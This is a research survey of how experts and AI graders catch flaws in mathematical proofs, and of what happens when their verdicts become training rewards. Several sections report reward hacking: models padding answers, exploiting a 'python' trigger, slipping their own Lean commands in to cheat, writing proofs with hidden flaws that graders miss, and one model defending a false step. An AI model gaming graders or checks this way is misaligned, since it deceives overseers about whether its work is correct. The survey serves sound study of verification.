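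The second batch of First Proof provides evidence against the worry that polished writing fools specialists. Referees found ChatGPT's answer to Problem 8 generally readable, but all of them rejected it because the crucial step was missing. Referees also complained about the writing in both successful answers to Problem 6 but still passed them. In these cases they evidently judged the answers by whether the model had dealt with the hard part rather than by style. Inglis and Alcock's eye-tracking results fit this, since the mathematicians they recorded did not skim a proof before reading it closely.

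However, First Proof's referees knew the human solutions. The experts who first approved Aletheia's answer to Problem 8 had neither the official solution nor much time, and they missed a gap in the hardest part of the proof.

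## What helps experts find flaws

Three experts missed a gap in Aletheia's first answer to Problem 8, which was found only on a closer reading. To miss fewer flaws, organisers can recruit more readers, show them a model's list of objections, or ask for a formal proof. They can also supply a reference solution, though in the ProofBench study this mainly helped an AI grader award partial points. These aids have mostly been tested on AI graders, so their effect on people is less certain.

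### More readers

Suppose that each reader misses 20% of flaws. If readers err independently, three of them all miss the same flaw only 0.8% of the time, since 0.2³ = 0.008. This calculation treats every flaw as equally hard to see. Suppose instead that 15% of flaws are hard, and that each reader misses 90% of the hard flaws and 7.6% of the rest. One reader still misses about 20% overall:

0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.076 ≈ 0.20.

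Three readers together, however, now miss

0.15 × 0.9³ + 0.85 × 0.076³ ≈ 0.11.

| Number of readers | Share of flaws that all miss, if equally hard | Share that all miss, if 15% are hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 13% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 9% |
| 10 | Practically none | 5% |

The readers in the last column often miss the same flaws because those flaws are hard for all of them, not because the readers influence each other. Experimenters could test which column is closer to the truth by planting flaws in proofs and giving each proof to two readers. Both readers would miss 13% of the flaws if the last column is right and 4% if the other column is.

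These figures assume that the panel rejects a proof as soon as one reader finds the flaw. If a panel of three decided by majority vote, it would miss about 16% of flaws in the mixed case, hardly better than a single reader, because two readers who missed a flaw would outvote the one who found it. A panel does better to examine an objection raised by only one reader than to settle it by vote.

The gains from repeated readings by one AI judge level off in the same way. Nie and colleagues asked a model for up to 64 separate verdicts on each solution to a set of university competition problems. With more votes, the judge at first rejected more of the flawed solutions, then stopped improving. Extra votes give a better estimate of how likely the model is to reject a proof, but they don't help with a flaw it nearly always misses. Human experts differ from each other more than repeated runs of one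 model do, so a panel of people should gain more from each extra reader.

Different models can also miss the same flaw. Nie and colleagues describe a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 50 years. Human readers missed a mistake in an earlier version, and so did 12 rounds of review with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra Pro, before the team's own checker, OSVerify, found it. If each round had had an independent 20% chance of catching the mistake, all 12 would have missed it only about 7% of the time. It is more likely that the mistake was hard for both models and that OSVerify helped because it searched differently.

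### Critiques written by models

A critique points to a particular step and explains what might be wrong with it, so the reader has something specific to check. In 2024 OpenAI tried this on code with CriticGPT, a model trained to point out bugs. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model did alone, and reported fewer nonexistent ones. Code reviewers can often test an objection by running the program, which is rarely possible with a proof.

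Dekoninck and colleagues introduced AI-written critiques partway through grading the Open Proof Corpus, after the judges had marked several hundred proofs. OpenAI's o4-mini summarised each proof and flagged possible gaps, but was told not to give a verdict. Judges reported that the critiques made them faster and better at detecting errors. To check whether the critiques were swaying the judges, the team compared how often human verdicts matched o4-mini's own verdicts before and after the change. They found no significant difference and concluded that the critiques had introduced no bias.

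That result is some evidence against over-reliance, but it doesn't support the judges' impression that they had become more accurate. If the summaries had helped them find many real errors that o4-mini had noticed and they would have missed, their agreement with o4-mini should have risen. The organisers also kept adjusting the mix of problems during the project, which could have offset any effect of the summaries on agreement. A better test would use proofs with known flaws and show the summaries to a random half of the judges.

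In *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, Toda (2026) gave AI models four published economics papers, each with an error he had helped identify or correct. The cleanest test was a 1985 paper by Jean Tirole, which contained an error that had gone unnoticed for about 40 years. Tirole argues in the proof that because a quantity linked to an asset's dividends shrinks to zero, the interest rate must approach the level it would have without dividends. This does not follow, because the interest rate could instead grow without limit while the economy's capital shrinks to zero.

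| Model | First answer about Tirole's proof | After Toda's challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Logically sound | Defended the step with bad arguments until Toda uploaded the published correction |
| Refine, a paid reviewing tool | Several issues, none serious | Accepted that the proof was incomplete and sketched a counterexample |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Correct | Accepted the gap, but offered a counterexample that broke one of the assumptions |
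| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | Correct result, not fully rigorous | Identified the flaw after one pointed question, and later proved a counterexample |

Every model at first endorsed the result, and none raised the real flaw until Toda directed it to the faulty step, which he could do because he already knew where the flaw was. A referee who suspected nothing would have received several reassuring reports from the same models, along with a list of what Toda called nitpicks.

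The result was more favourable for a second paper, by Narayana Kocherlakota. Its proof assumed that a sequence that does not converge must keep making jumps of at least some fixed size. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro found the mistake on the first prompt and gave the counterexample sin(log(t + 1)), which swings between −1 and 1 for ever, but more and more slowly. It also wrote a correct proof that Toda considers more elegant than his own published proof. Toda's summary that no model located a true error "without substantial human guidance" therefore fits Tirole's paper but not this one. But the correction to Kocherlakota's paper appeared in 2023, so the model may have seen it in training. For Tirole's paper, Toda switched off web search, and the model's counterexample differed from the published one.

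Toda tested no sound papers, so his study gives no false-alarm rate. It also doesn't show whether the models would have backed down just as readily if he had challenged them on a correct step. The models date from the first half of 2026, and OSVerify has since found errors in OpenAI preprints without anyone pointing them out. Still, the Tirole case is a good reason to give little weight to a model's approval of a proof.

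Checking a model's objections takes time, and many of them are wrong. Suppose one proof in ten is flawed and a model produces five objections to every proof, including the real flaw whenever there is one. The reader then has to check 50 objections for every real flaw. After dozens of wrong objections, a tired reader may dismiss the correct one too.

Readers may also relax where the model has raised no objection. Suppose a reader working alone misses 20% of flaws, and a model flags 60% of them. If the reader recognises every flagged flaw and reads the rest as carefully as before, the miss rate falls to 0.4 × 20% = 8%. But if the reader skims the unflagged passages and misses half of the flaws there, the miss rate is 0.4 × 50% = 20%, the same as without the model. Having readers form their own view before they see the critique would reduce this risk, but it would also save less time. Debate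 between two models is another option, but it may add little when the judge can already see the whole argument.

### Checking every step

Some researchers have tried to make AI checkers more reliable by giving them a fixed procedure. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* describes a checker that tries to write out each step of a proof in full, on the theory that a bad step will resist expansion. It works as follows:

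1. The checker splits the proof into small deductions and marks each one "open".
2. For each deduction, it lists the earlier statements in the proof that the deduction uses, the outside results it needs, and the routine rules that connect them.
3. It states every outside result exactly as the proof uses it, with a proof or a precise source, and confirms that the result applies.
4. It marks the deduction "verified" if nothing is missing. It marks it "flawed" only if it can name a definite error, which it must then confirm in a separate investigation.
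5. It accepts the proof if it has verified every deduction. It rejects the proof if it confirms a flaw, or if five rounds in a row bring no progress.

The checker may not replace the author's argument with a better one. This rule exists because experienced readers often silently correct what they read.

The test covered 21 proofs from First Proof's first batch, 10 flawed and 11 valid, and compared the procedure with simpler ways of using similar models.

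| Method | Flawed proofs rejected, of 10 | Valid proofs accepted, of 11 | Total correct, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 judges the whole proof | 7.67 | 8.33 | 16 |
| Codex 5.4 judges the whole proof | 8 | 7.33 | 15.33 |
| Codex 5.4 judges each sentence in turn | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Full step-level procedure | 10 | 8 | 18 |

The fractions are averages over three trials. The full procedure missed no flaws, but it had the same total score as plain sentence-by-sentence reading because it caught one more flawed proof and wrongly rejected one more valid one. Even with ten successes out of ten, the true miss rate could be as high as 26%. The proofs had been public for some time, so the models might have seen discussions of them. The researcher discarded any run whose logs showed this. Gemini 3.1 Pro classified all 21 proofs correctly when simply asked to find flaws or gaps, which the researcher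 attributes at least partly to possible leakage.

The valid proofs that failed are the kind a specialist can quickly confirm as correct. Two of them, both answers to Problem 10, divide by the diagonal entries of a matrix. The stated condition allows some of these entries to be zero, but experts in the field assume they are positive. If a checker reports exactly which assumption it could not justify, a specialist can settle the question in a minute. Graders who relied only on the checker's verdict would have rejected a correct proof.

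### Separating the search for errors from the verdict

The OSVerify system of Nie and colleagues divides the work between a proposer and a validator. The proposer flags anything that might be wrong, even if it may turn out not to be an error. It checks the whole solution, then each half, then each quarter, always with the full text available. The validator takes one alleged error at a time and judges 16 times whether it is nonexistent, minor or substantial. The solution's score is the highest share of "substantial" votes that any alleged error receives, and OSVerify rejects solutions whose score reaches a chosen threshold.

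Nie and colleagues assume that valid solutions are rare and that rejecting one is a serious loss, so they set the threshold to limit false rejections. The method is "one-sided" because it fixes the false rejection rate at, say, 5% and then lets through as few flawed solutions as possible. The table gives the miss rates at that setting for gpt-oss-120b, a fairly weak model. The voting column gives the miss rates when the same model simply judges each solution 16 times.

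| Test set | Voting | OSVerify | OSVerify with trained validator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putnam100, university competition | 61.6% | 29.6% | 10.4% |
| Hard2Verify, competition level | 30.8% | 15.3% | 16.8% |
| FirstProof-Eval, research level | 64.1% | 42.0% | 37.7% |

On average, OSVerify sent human reviewers 46% fewer flawed solutions than voting did, and 57% fewer after the researchers trained the validator. The gain was smallest on research proofs, where the trained version still passed more than a third of the flawed ones. If one submission in ten is correct, experts would read about 4.6 proofs for each valid one, compared with 7.1 under voting. The numbers would probably be somewhat worse in practice, because Nie and colleagues chose the threshold using the same solutions they used to measure performance.

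On the research-level set, Nie and colleagues found that the model was much better at judging whether a single alleged error was fatal than whether a whole solution contained a fatal flaw, which explains the improvement. It scored 0.90 on alleged errors and 0.68 on whole solutions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If the same holds for people, experts' time is better spent judging alleged errors than searching for them, provided that somebody or something else searches thoroughly.

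### The Ramanujan Challenge

*Ramanujan Challenge Results* (Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest recent trial of organised checking, which used submissions from the public. The team posed eight unpublished results and two open conjectures, all formulas for constants such as π that anyone can check numerically. They received 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of proofs and over a million lines of code.

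Their pipeline first runs the code and records whether it works. One AI agent then summarises the written proof and lists its problems, while another does the same for the code without seeing the proof. A third agent compares the two summaries and lists any conflicts, and a grader uses all of this to reach a verdict. Keeping the agents apart prevents the summary of the code from just repeating the proof's claims.

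Sorani and colleagues tested the pipeline on three AI graders: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. Human reviewers had marked each submission correct, partial or seriously flawed. A false pass meant that the AI grader accepted a submission the reviewers had not marked correct.

| Measure, all three graders together | Written proofs, without and with pipeline | Code, without and with pipeline |
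|---|---|---|
| False passes, as a share of all verdicts | 7.1%, 4.9% | 23.6%, 11.7% |
| AI grader stricter than humans | 13.9%, 18.0% | 8.3%, 10.8% |
| Agreement with humans | 66.2%, 63.3% | 54.2%, 63.3% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.50, 0.46 | 0.26, 0.39 |

For written proofs, the pipeline made the graders harsher but no more accurate overall. False passes fell by a factor of 2.5 for GPT-6 Luna, but by only about a third for the three graders together, from roughly 29 to 20 of 411 verdicts. Dividing by all 411 verdicts understates the miss rate, which is the share of flawed proofs that the graders passed, because some of the proofs were correct. The most common human verdict covered 39.4% of the proofs, which means that between 61% and 79% were not fully correct. The miss rate therefore fell from between 9% and 12% to between 6% and 8%.

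The pipeline helped more with grading code. Without it, the graders agreed with the humans only as often as they would have by always giving the most common verdict. Code that runs without errors can still verify only part of a proof, and comparing it with the written argument helps show what it leaves out.

Some of the pipeline's apparent harshness may be justified, because the human verdicts are imperfect. One mathematician familiar with the research judged the written proofs for all the main problems, consulting the problems' authors. The reviewers also saw AI summaries of each submission and paid special attention to the issues raised in them. Sorani and colleagues say this did not replace a full reading, but no one graded the same proofs without the summaries, so the study cannot show whether the summaries helped the reviewers.

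### What a formal proof settles

Formal proofs let a computer check the deductions, so that part doesn't depend on readers who may be tired or too trusting. When Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, accepts a proof, every step follows from the stated definitions and axioms. Formalising an old argument can also expose flaws in it. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups, and its original proof fills thousands of journal pages by about a hundred mathematicians. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, describes a complete formal version of 43 million lines. While producing it, they found a problem in a published argument for one of the main theorems and had to take a different route.

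Someone who receives a formal proof still has to run the check, which can be a lot of work. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, recounts an attempt to compile Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's last theorem. The 13 million lines overwhelmed the blogger's computer, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores. The code must also contain no placeholders, such as Lean's "sorry" command, which lets an author leave a step unproved, and no extra axioms that assume what is in doubt. A program can detect both, as the Ramanujan Challenge's scripts did. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, the kind of fault that could let a false proof through.

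Checking whether the formal statement means what the author claims is harder. Xena reports that, of the 290 OpenAI theorems that came with at least some Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not said that this code did. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily conclude that a computer had confirmed the whole result.

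An error in stating a theorem can be caught if it makes the theorem false, because a false statement should have no proof. Xena gives this as the best evidence that the formal classification of finite simple groups is stated correctly. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and the blogger had met nobody who claimed to have checked those for the most exceptional groups. But if a definition had left out one of these groups, the list would have been incomplete and the theorem false.

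This test does not catch a statement that is too weak. For example, a theorem about all natural numbers less than zero is true whatever its conclusion, because no such numbers exist, and Lean will accept a proof of it. Weak statements are therefore the more dangerous kind, and finding them takes someone who knows what the theorem is supposed to establish.

### The Yang–Mills committee

In November 2026, a committee of five physicists chaired by David Gross examined OpenAI's formal proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, and constructing it rigorously had been a famous open problem. The committee began with the Lean version and left 1,147 pages of other material for later, according to Lausson (2026) in *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète*.

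In *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) explained on 3 November that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in the Lean code with those that physicists and mathematicians normally use, and with the informal account of the proof. Lean could not make these comparisons.

The comparison turned up a problem. In their statement of 25 November, Douglas and colleagues wrote that the formal theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to show that the theory constructed was Yang–Mills theory. Suppose someone claims to have built a square and proves that the shape has four equal sides. The proof is correct, but a slanted diamond would also pass, so an expert has to test for right angles too. The committee similarly wrote stronger tests, and OpenAI's construction passed them.

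The claim held up, but the original formal theorem had not proved it, and it took specialists to notice. They also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work behind the construction, another fault that no proof checker tests for. Few theorems will get this much attention. Five senior physicists spent weeks on one result, and they marked the rest of OpenAI's material as unassessed when they released it on 25 November.

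Most people who rely on a formal proof can't do such an examination themselves. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes results verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He argues that a certificate is a poor substitute for a reader who tries to refute the claim and comes to understand it in the process. Trying to refute a claim is also how a reader would notice that its formal statement is too weak. People who stop reading because a computer has verified the proof may miss this error, which is the one kind the computer cannot detect.

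The risk grows when authors build on each other's formal work. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (Guu, 2026) describes joining two large formal libraries to prove a theorem that links number theory to the largest of the exceptional simple groups. Checking what the definitions mean takes a lot of work, so authors may be tempted to keep producing code and treat successful compilation as enough. Later theorems then depend on definitions whose meaning nobody has checked, which Guu calls "semantic debt". Definitions can also change as a library grows, so an expert's approval of a statement may no longer hold after an update, even though every proof still compiles.

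## Expert verdicts as a training signal

A grader who passes a flawed proof in a contest gives one contestant too many points, but if developers train a model on that verdict, the model becomes slightly more likely to write that kind of flawed proof again. Wen and colleagues showed that training a model on human approval can make its wrong answers harder for non-specialists to catch. Training on experts' verdicts could likewise make flawed proofs harder for experts to catch.

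### Three routes into training

The most direct way to train a model on expert verdicts is to use them as rewards. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several proofs of a problem, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Experts grade too slowly to keep this up for long. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run for Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra that used 2,048 proofs per step. At their usual pace, the Open Proof Corpus's 13 judges would have needed more than ten days to grade the proofs for a single step.

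Developers usually train an AI grader on expert scores and use it to supply the rewards. If an expert missed a flaw, the AI grader learns from an example in which the flaw counts as correct. It can then repeat that mistake on every proof the model writes.

Developers can also use verdicts to select proofs. A model writes many proofs, a grader picks the best one, and the developers either train the model to imitate that proof or submit it as the answer.

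### DeepSeekMath-V2

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, give a detailed account of the route through an AI grader. They trained a "verifier" to grade proofs and a "generator" to write them:

1. They collected 17,503 contest problems and had an earlier model write proofs. Experts scored a sample of these as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed).
2. The verifier learned to list a proof's problems and give it a score. Its reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and the expert's.
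3. Experts then scored the verifier's criticisms, and the team trained a "meta-verifier" to predict those scores. From then on, the team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's score for its criticisms.
4. The generator learned to write proofs that the verifier scored highly. It also had to assess its own proof, which counted for 24% of its reward.
5. The improved generator produced flaws that were harder to find, and the team used these proofs to retrain the verifier.

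The third step matters because a verifier can give a flawed proof the right score while citing errors that don't exist. With the meta-verifier's feedback, the average quality of the verifier's criticisms rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its proof scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier also measured this improvement, and the verifier had been trained to raise that number, so new expert ratings would be stronger evidence.

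Checking the criticisms protects against invented errors but not against flaws that the experts missed. Suppose an expert gives a fatally flawed proof a score of 1. A verifier that finds the flaw and gives 0 gets a reward of 1 − |0 − 1| = 0, while one that misses the flaw and gives 1 gets the full reward. Multiplying by the quality of the criticism cannot help the first verifier, because its reward is already zero.

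The generator has a similar problem. The table applies the reward formula, assuming that the meta-verifier gives the self-assessment full marks.

| Proof | Verifier's score | Generator's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Fatal flaw, verifier finds it | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw, verifier finds it | 0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| Fatal flaw, verifier misses it | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
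| Fatal flaw, verifier misses it | 1 | 0 | 0.76 |

A generator earns more reward by admitting a flaw in its proof if the verifier finds the flaw, but loses 0.24 by admitting one that the verifier misses. Moshkov and colleagues largely copied this reward design for Nemotron but dropped the self-assessment, which removes both effects.

In the last two rounds, Shao and colleagues no longer used experts to label new proofs. The verifier analysed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every analysis that reported a problem. If enough of the harshest analyses held up, the proof got their score. If none of the reported problems held up, it got a 1. The team discarded unclear cases or sent them to experts. The automatic labels agreed well with expert judgments in the team's checks. However, a proof with a flaw that the verifier almost always misses would get a 1, and that label would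 then train the next verifier to miss the flaw too.

### Choosing the best of several proofs

Ma and colleagues tested how well AI graders could pick the best of several proofs, using 29 problems from 2025. OpenAI's o3 wrote 16 proofs for each problem, experts scored all 464, and each AI grader then chose one proof per problem. The best grader had a reference solution and a marking scheme, graded each proof five times and took the median score. The proofs it chose had an average expert score of 4.14 out of 7. The proofs chosen by a grader that only labelled proofs correct or incorrect averaged 2.48, partly because it could not rank the proofs it passed. Always choosing the proof with the highest expert score would have given an average of 4.62.

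The AI grader therefore came close to the experts, but the test cannot detect flaws that the experts missed. If the experts gave a flawed proof 7 points, a grader that picked it got full credit. In the mistakes that Ma and colleagues could see, their grader tended to overscore proofs that followed the structure of the marking scheme or used sophisticated techniques, even when a central claim was false.

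Selection can also yield a bad proof because there is no good one. Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* that only 14 of the 29 problems had any proof that scored 6 or more. On the other 15, even a perfect grader has to choose a flawed proof. Developers who train on the selected proofs therefore need a minimum score as well as a ranking.

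Giving the model more attempts does not make an accepted proof more likely to be correct. Suppose that 1% of a model's proofs are correct, 5% have a flaw the grader misses, and the grader rejects the rest. With one attempt, the grader accepts a proof 6% of the time. With 16 attempts, it accepts at least one 63% of the time, but the chosen proof is still flawed in five cases out of six.

Nemotron's system for the 2026 IMO used selection on a much larger scale. Three versions of the model wrote 384 proofs per problem in the first round. Two of those versions together judged each proof 16 times, and the search accepted a proof only if it received full marks every time. Otherwise the system revised its best attempts for up to eight rounds. Each finalist then received 48 more judgments. Official graders awarded the submissions 30 of 42 points, one more than the gold-medal cutoff.

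### Random and systematic mistakes

Suppose a grader passes 20% of flawed proofs and fails 20% of correct ones at random. If a pass is rewarded with 1 and a fail with 0, correct proofs average 0.8 and flawed ones 0.2. Training still favours correct proofs, but more slowly than with a perfect grader, because the gap in average reward is 0.6 instead of 1. Every kind of flaw is equally likely to pass, so the model cannot raise its reward by switching from one kind of flaw to another.

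Experiments on other tasks support this. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained a model to write short programs and randomly reversed the test results for whole groups of answers. With 20% of groups reversed, the model's final score was within one percentage point of its score with accurate rewards, although the margin of error allows a loss of almost three points. They chose the errors at random each time, so their result does not cover graders who miss the same flaw every time.

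In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared random grading mistakes with systematic ones. They trained small models on sums with decimals, where a program can compute the right answer, and built different mistakes into the grader.

| Mistake built into the grader | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random errors | Slower improvement, similar final level |
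| Fails correct answers in one format | Slower improvement, similar final level |
| Passes answers close to the right one | Stops improving too early |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops improving too early |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | Falls almost to zero |

Systematic false rejections did little lasting harm because the model learned to avoid the format that triggered them, but systematic false acceptances did much more. A model can add "Certainly" to a real solution, but the one trained with "python" learned to write code and then state an arbitrary number. Accuracy could collapse even when the grader at first passed very few wrong answers, so the grader's initial error rate did not predict the outcome. The grader that passes nearly correct answers resembles an expert who accepts proofs with small gaps. If those proofs earn full reward, training does not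 push the model to close the gaps.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model gives four kinds of answers: correct proofs, proofs with a hidden flaw, proofs with an obvious flaw that graders nearly always catch, and partial answers that do not claim to be complete. The reward is 1 if graders pass an answer and 0 otherwise, so an average reward of 0.6 for proofs with a hidden flaw means graders pass 60% of them.

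Training multiplies each kind's starting share by exp(reward/0.2), then rescales the shares to total 100%. These shares are the exact optimum when training maximises average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model, where 0.2 sets the penalty's strength. The example assumes that training reaches this optimum and that the graders and the average reward for each kind stay the same.

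| Kind of answer | Average reward | Multiplier | Easier problem, before and after | Hard problem, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct proof | 0.95 | 116 | 10%, 80% | 0.1%, 4% |
| Hidden flaw | 0.60 | 20 | 10%, 14% | 10%, 65% |
| Open flaw | 0.05 | 1.3 | 30%, 3% | 30%, 12% |
| Honest partial answer | 0 | 1 | 50%, 3% | 59.9%, 19% |

Training works well on the easier problem even though the graders miss some flaws, because correct proofs start out as common as proofs with hidden flaws and have a much larger multiplier. On the hard problem, correct proofs are too rare for their multiplier to matter much, and the model mostly learns to write proofs with hidden flaws. Its average reward still rises from 0.08 to 0.43, which would look like rapid progress to the developers.

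The miss rate also rises, although the graders have not changed. Before training, they pass 19% of the flawed proofs on either problem. Afterwards they pass 51%, because more flaws are hidden. A miss rate measured before training can therefore be far too low for the trained model.

If the graders instead passed 19% of flawed proofs at random, hidden flaws on the easier problem would fall from 10% to 2%. On the hard problem, flawed proofs of both kinds would still rise from 40% to 59% of answers. Even with random misses, a full attempt has a higher expected reward than an honest partial answer, which receives no reward.

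Now suppose that a rejected full proof loses 1 point. Graders pass 60% of proofs with hidden flaws and reject 40%, so these proofs average 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points. Correct proofs average 0.9 points and proofs with open flaws −0.9. On the hard problem, proofs with hidden flaws then make up only about 28% of answers, and partial answers about 62%. Proofs with hidden flaws still score higher on average than partial answers, as they would with any penalty below 1.5 points.

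Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, found a similar result in experiments on maths problems with numerical answers. Their AI graders sometimes passed absurd answers, such as a single bracket. For each type of absurd answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it before training by how often the grader passed it. In all 12 main runs where the model learned to exploit the grader, it first exploited the type with the highest product. The type that the grader passed most often came first in only six of those runs.

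Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method rewards an answer by how many standard deviations it beats the average attempt at the same problem. A passing answer scores about 2.5 if it is the only one of eight to pass, but only about 0.5 if six pass. A single flawed proof that passes on a hard problem can therefore have a large effect on the model.

### Evidence of grader exploitation in proof training

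Models can exploit AI graders on simpler mathematics. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model trained on school maths with a small AI judge. The model's scores from the judge rose sharply, but its accuracy peaked early, and it began filling its answers with brackets and HTML tags. An expert would reject such answers at once, so this is weak evidence about whether experts can catch subtle flaws.

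The evidence for proofs is thinner. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) examines a system that revises a proof until an AI grader passes it five times in a row. One proof that passed included the admission "I have not found a complete solution". After such an admission, the grader apparently checked only whether the lemmas were true. The system produced this proof through repeated revision, without any training, but training could reward the same trick.

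At the 2026 IMO, Nemotron's own graders and a separate panel of AI models both estimated its total at about 32 points, two more than it received. Both overrated its proofs of Problems 3 and 6, which earned one point each from the official graders. Moshkov and colleagues attribute this to a "shared blind spot" in AI graders. That seems right, since random errors would be unlikely to affect the same two proofs. The shared error does not show that training made the flaws harder to see, because the system had also searched through hundreds of proofs for those its graders rated highest.

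Li, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling*, used DeepSeekMath-V2 to reward another model, SU-01. They considered this reward "more vulnerable to judge artifacts" than checking final answers, so as a precaution they replaced malformed or highly repetitive outputs before grading. They do not report how often SU-01 tried to exploit the grader. The filter does not catch a well-written false lemma.

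Other results suggest that training on AI graders' scores mostly produces real improvement. Experts judged that DeepSeekMath-V2's best proofs solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, and they gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam. The official graders gave Nemotron full marks on four of its six problems. Models that had mainly learned to fool the AI graders would have done much worse.

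In *QED-Nano*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained a small model using scores from an AI grader with marking schemes, and checked whether the model had learned to exploit the grader. An experienced evaluator read a sample of its proofs and found "no clear evidence of reward hacking". The evaluator agreed with the AI grader on most problems, though the AI grader was sometimes slightly more generous. The one large disagreement was over a proof for a 2025 IMO problem, a long calculation with an algebra error and too many gaps. Qu and colleagues do not regard that as exploitation, because other models often tried the same approach.

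Their check has two weaknesses. One person read a limited sample, and the comparison was with Gemini 3 Pro, which graded the final tests, rather than GPT-OSS-20B, which supplied the rewards in training. A more direct test would compare how often experts pass flawed proofs written before and after training. None of these proof-training studies did this.

### Remedies

Penalties for wrong claims reduce the incentive to bluff, but only for flaws that the grader finds. First Proof's negative marks did little to discourage wrong answers, though they applied only during the test, not during training.

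Rewards for honesty also need careful calibration. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models to judge whether short programs were correct. Models received a fixed reward for answering "correct", without any check, but were rewarded for answering "buggy" only if they gave an input that made the program fail. In the main experiments, models kept reporting bugs if the reward for a confirmed bug, multiplied by the model's initial success rate at finding one, exceeded the reward for "correct". But when it was three times as large, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. An AI proof grader could similarly report errors in correct proofs if its developers rewarded it too heavily for finding them.

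Fresh audits of accepted answers add information that the training process lacks. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove that no one can tell from the training record alone which accepted answers are wrong, because it contains only the grader's verdicts, which would be the same whether or not those answers were correct. By using true labels for some accepted answers, they could adjust training to reduce errors and increase correct answers, and small experiments confirmed this.

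Experts who audit proofs sometimes label them incorrectly. Suppose 5% of accepted proofs share a particular flaw. A random sample of 60 then has a 95% chance of including at least one proof with that flaw. If auditors notice the flaw only 40% of the time, they need to read about 150 proofs to have the same chance of catching it. Auditors therefore need more time than the original graders, and should ideally be specialists who did not supply the original labels.

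Auditing graders before training takes less effort. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain access-control decisions, a task where a program can determine exactly which reasons matter. One faulty grader did not penalise irrelevant reasons. Models trained with it padded their explanations, and their true score fell from 0.73 to 0.67 while the score from the faulty grader reached 0.94. Before training, the team had tested each grader on prepared explanations of known quality, and the results predicted which kind of failure would follow. A similar test for proofs would plant many kinds of errors and measure both how often graders miss each kind and how often the model makes it.

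Developers can also retrain the grader as they discover new flaws. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) describes a verifier whose reward depends on whether its analysis agrees with the experts' analysis, so it earns less for reaching the right verdict for the wrong reason. The verifier accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all pass. However, retraining may not stop the model being graded from finding new patterns to exploit. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploitable pattern in each of four runs, the model exploited another in every run.

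Another approach gives the model fewer chances to exploit the grader. Mahdavi, Farhadi and colleagues (2026), in *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, use an AI grader only to prepare training examples, and accept a solution only if repeated gradings agree. The model trained on these examples never receives the grader's scores, so it cannot adapt to them by trial and error, though it can still copy a flaw from an example that passed. It averaged 1.15 out of 7 on olympiad problems, compared with 0.97 after training on ordinary examples, so the method has not yet produced a strong prover.

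Formal checks remove the need to judge each step, though models can exploit them too. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a model's success rate at writing Lean proofs rose sharply around the 80th step of training. The reward program allowed the model to add its own commands and definitions, and the model had used them to cheat. After the developers fixed the program, the cheating largely stopped. A loophole in a program is easier to close than a blind spot shared by experts, because stricter software can recheck every earlier proof. Checking that the formal statement matches the original problem still takes judgment. *Magenta* (2026) uses an AI judge for this, so the process again depends on a grader that can make mistakes.

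### Whether expert labels are good enough

The main argument for expert labels is that models trained largely through AI graders now write olympiad proofs that official graders accept, so the experts' mistakes have not prevented progress. Random mistakes slow training without misdirecting it, and developers can reduce them by having more experts grade each proof. Experts can also check an AI grader's criticisms, which Shao and colleagues found easier than searching for errors from scratch.

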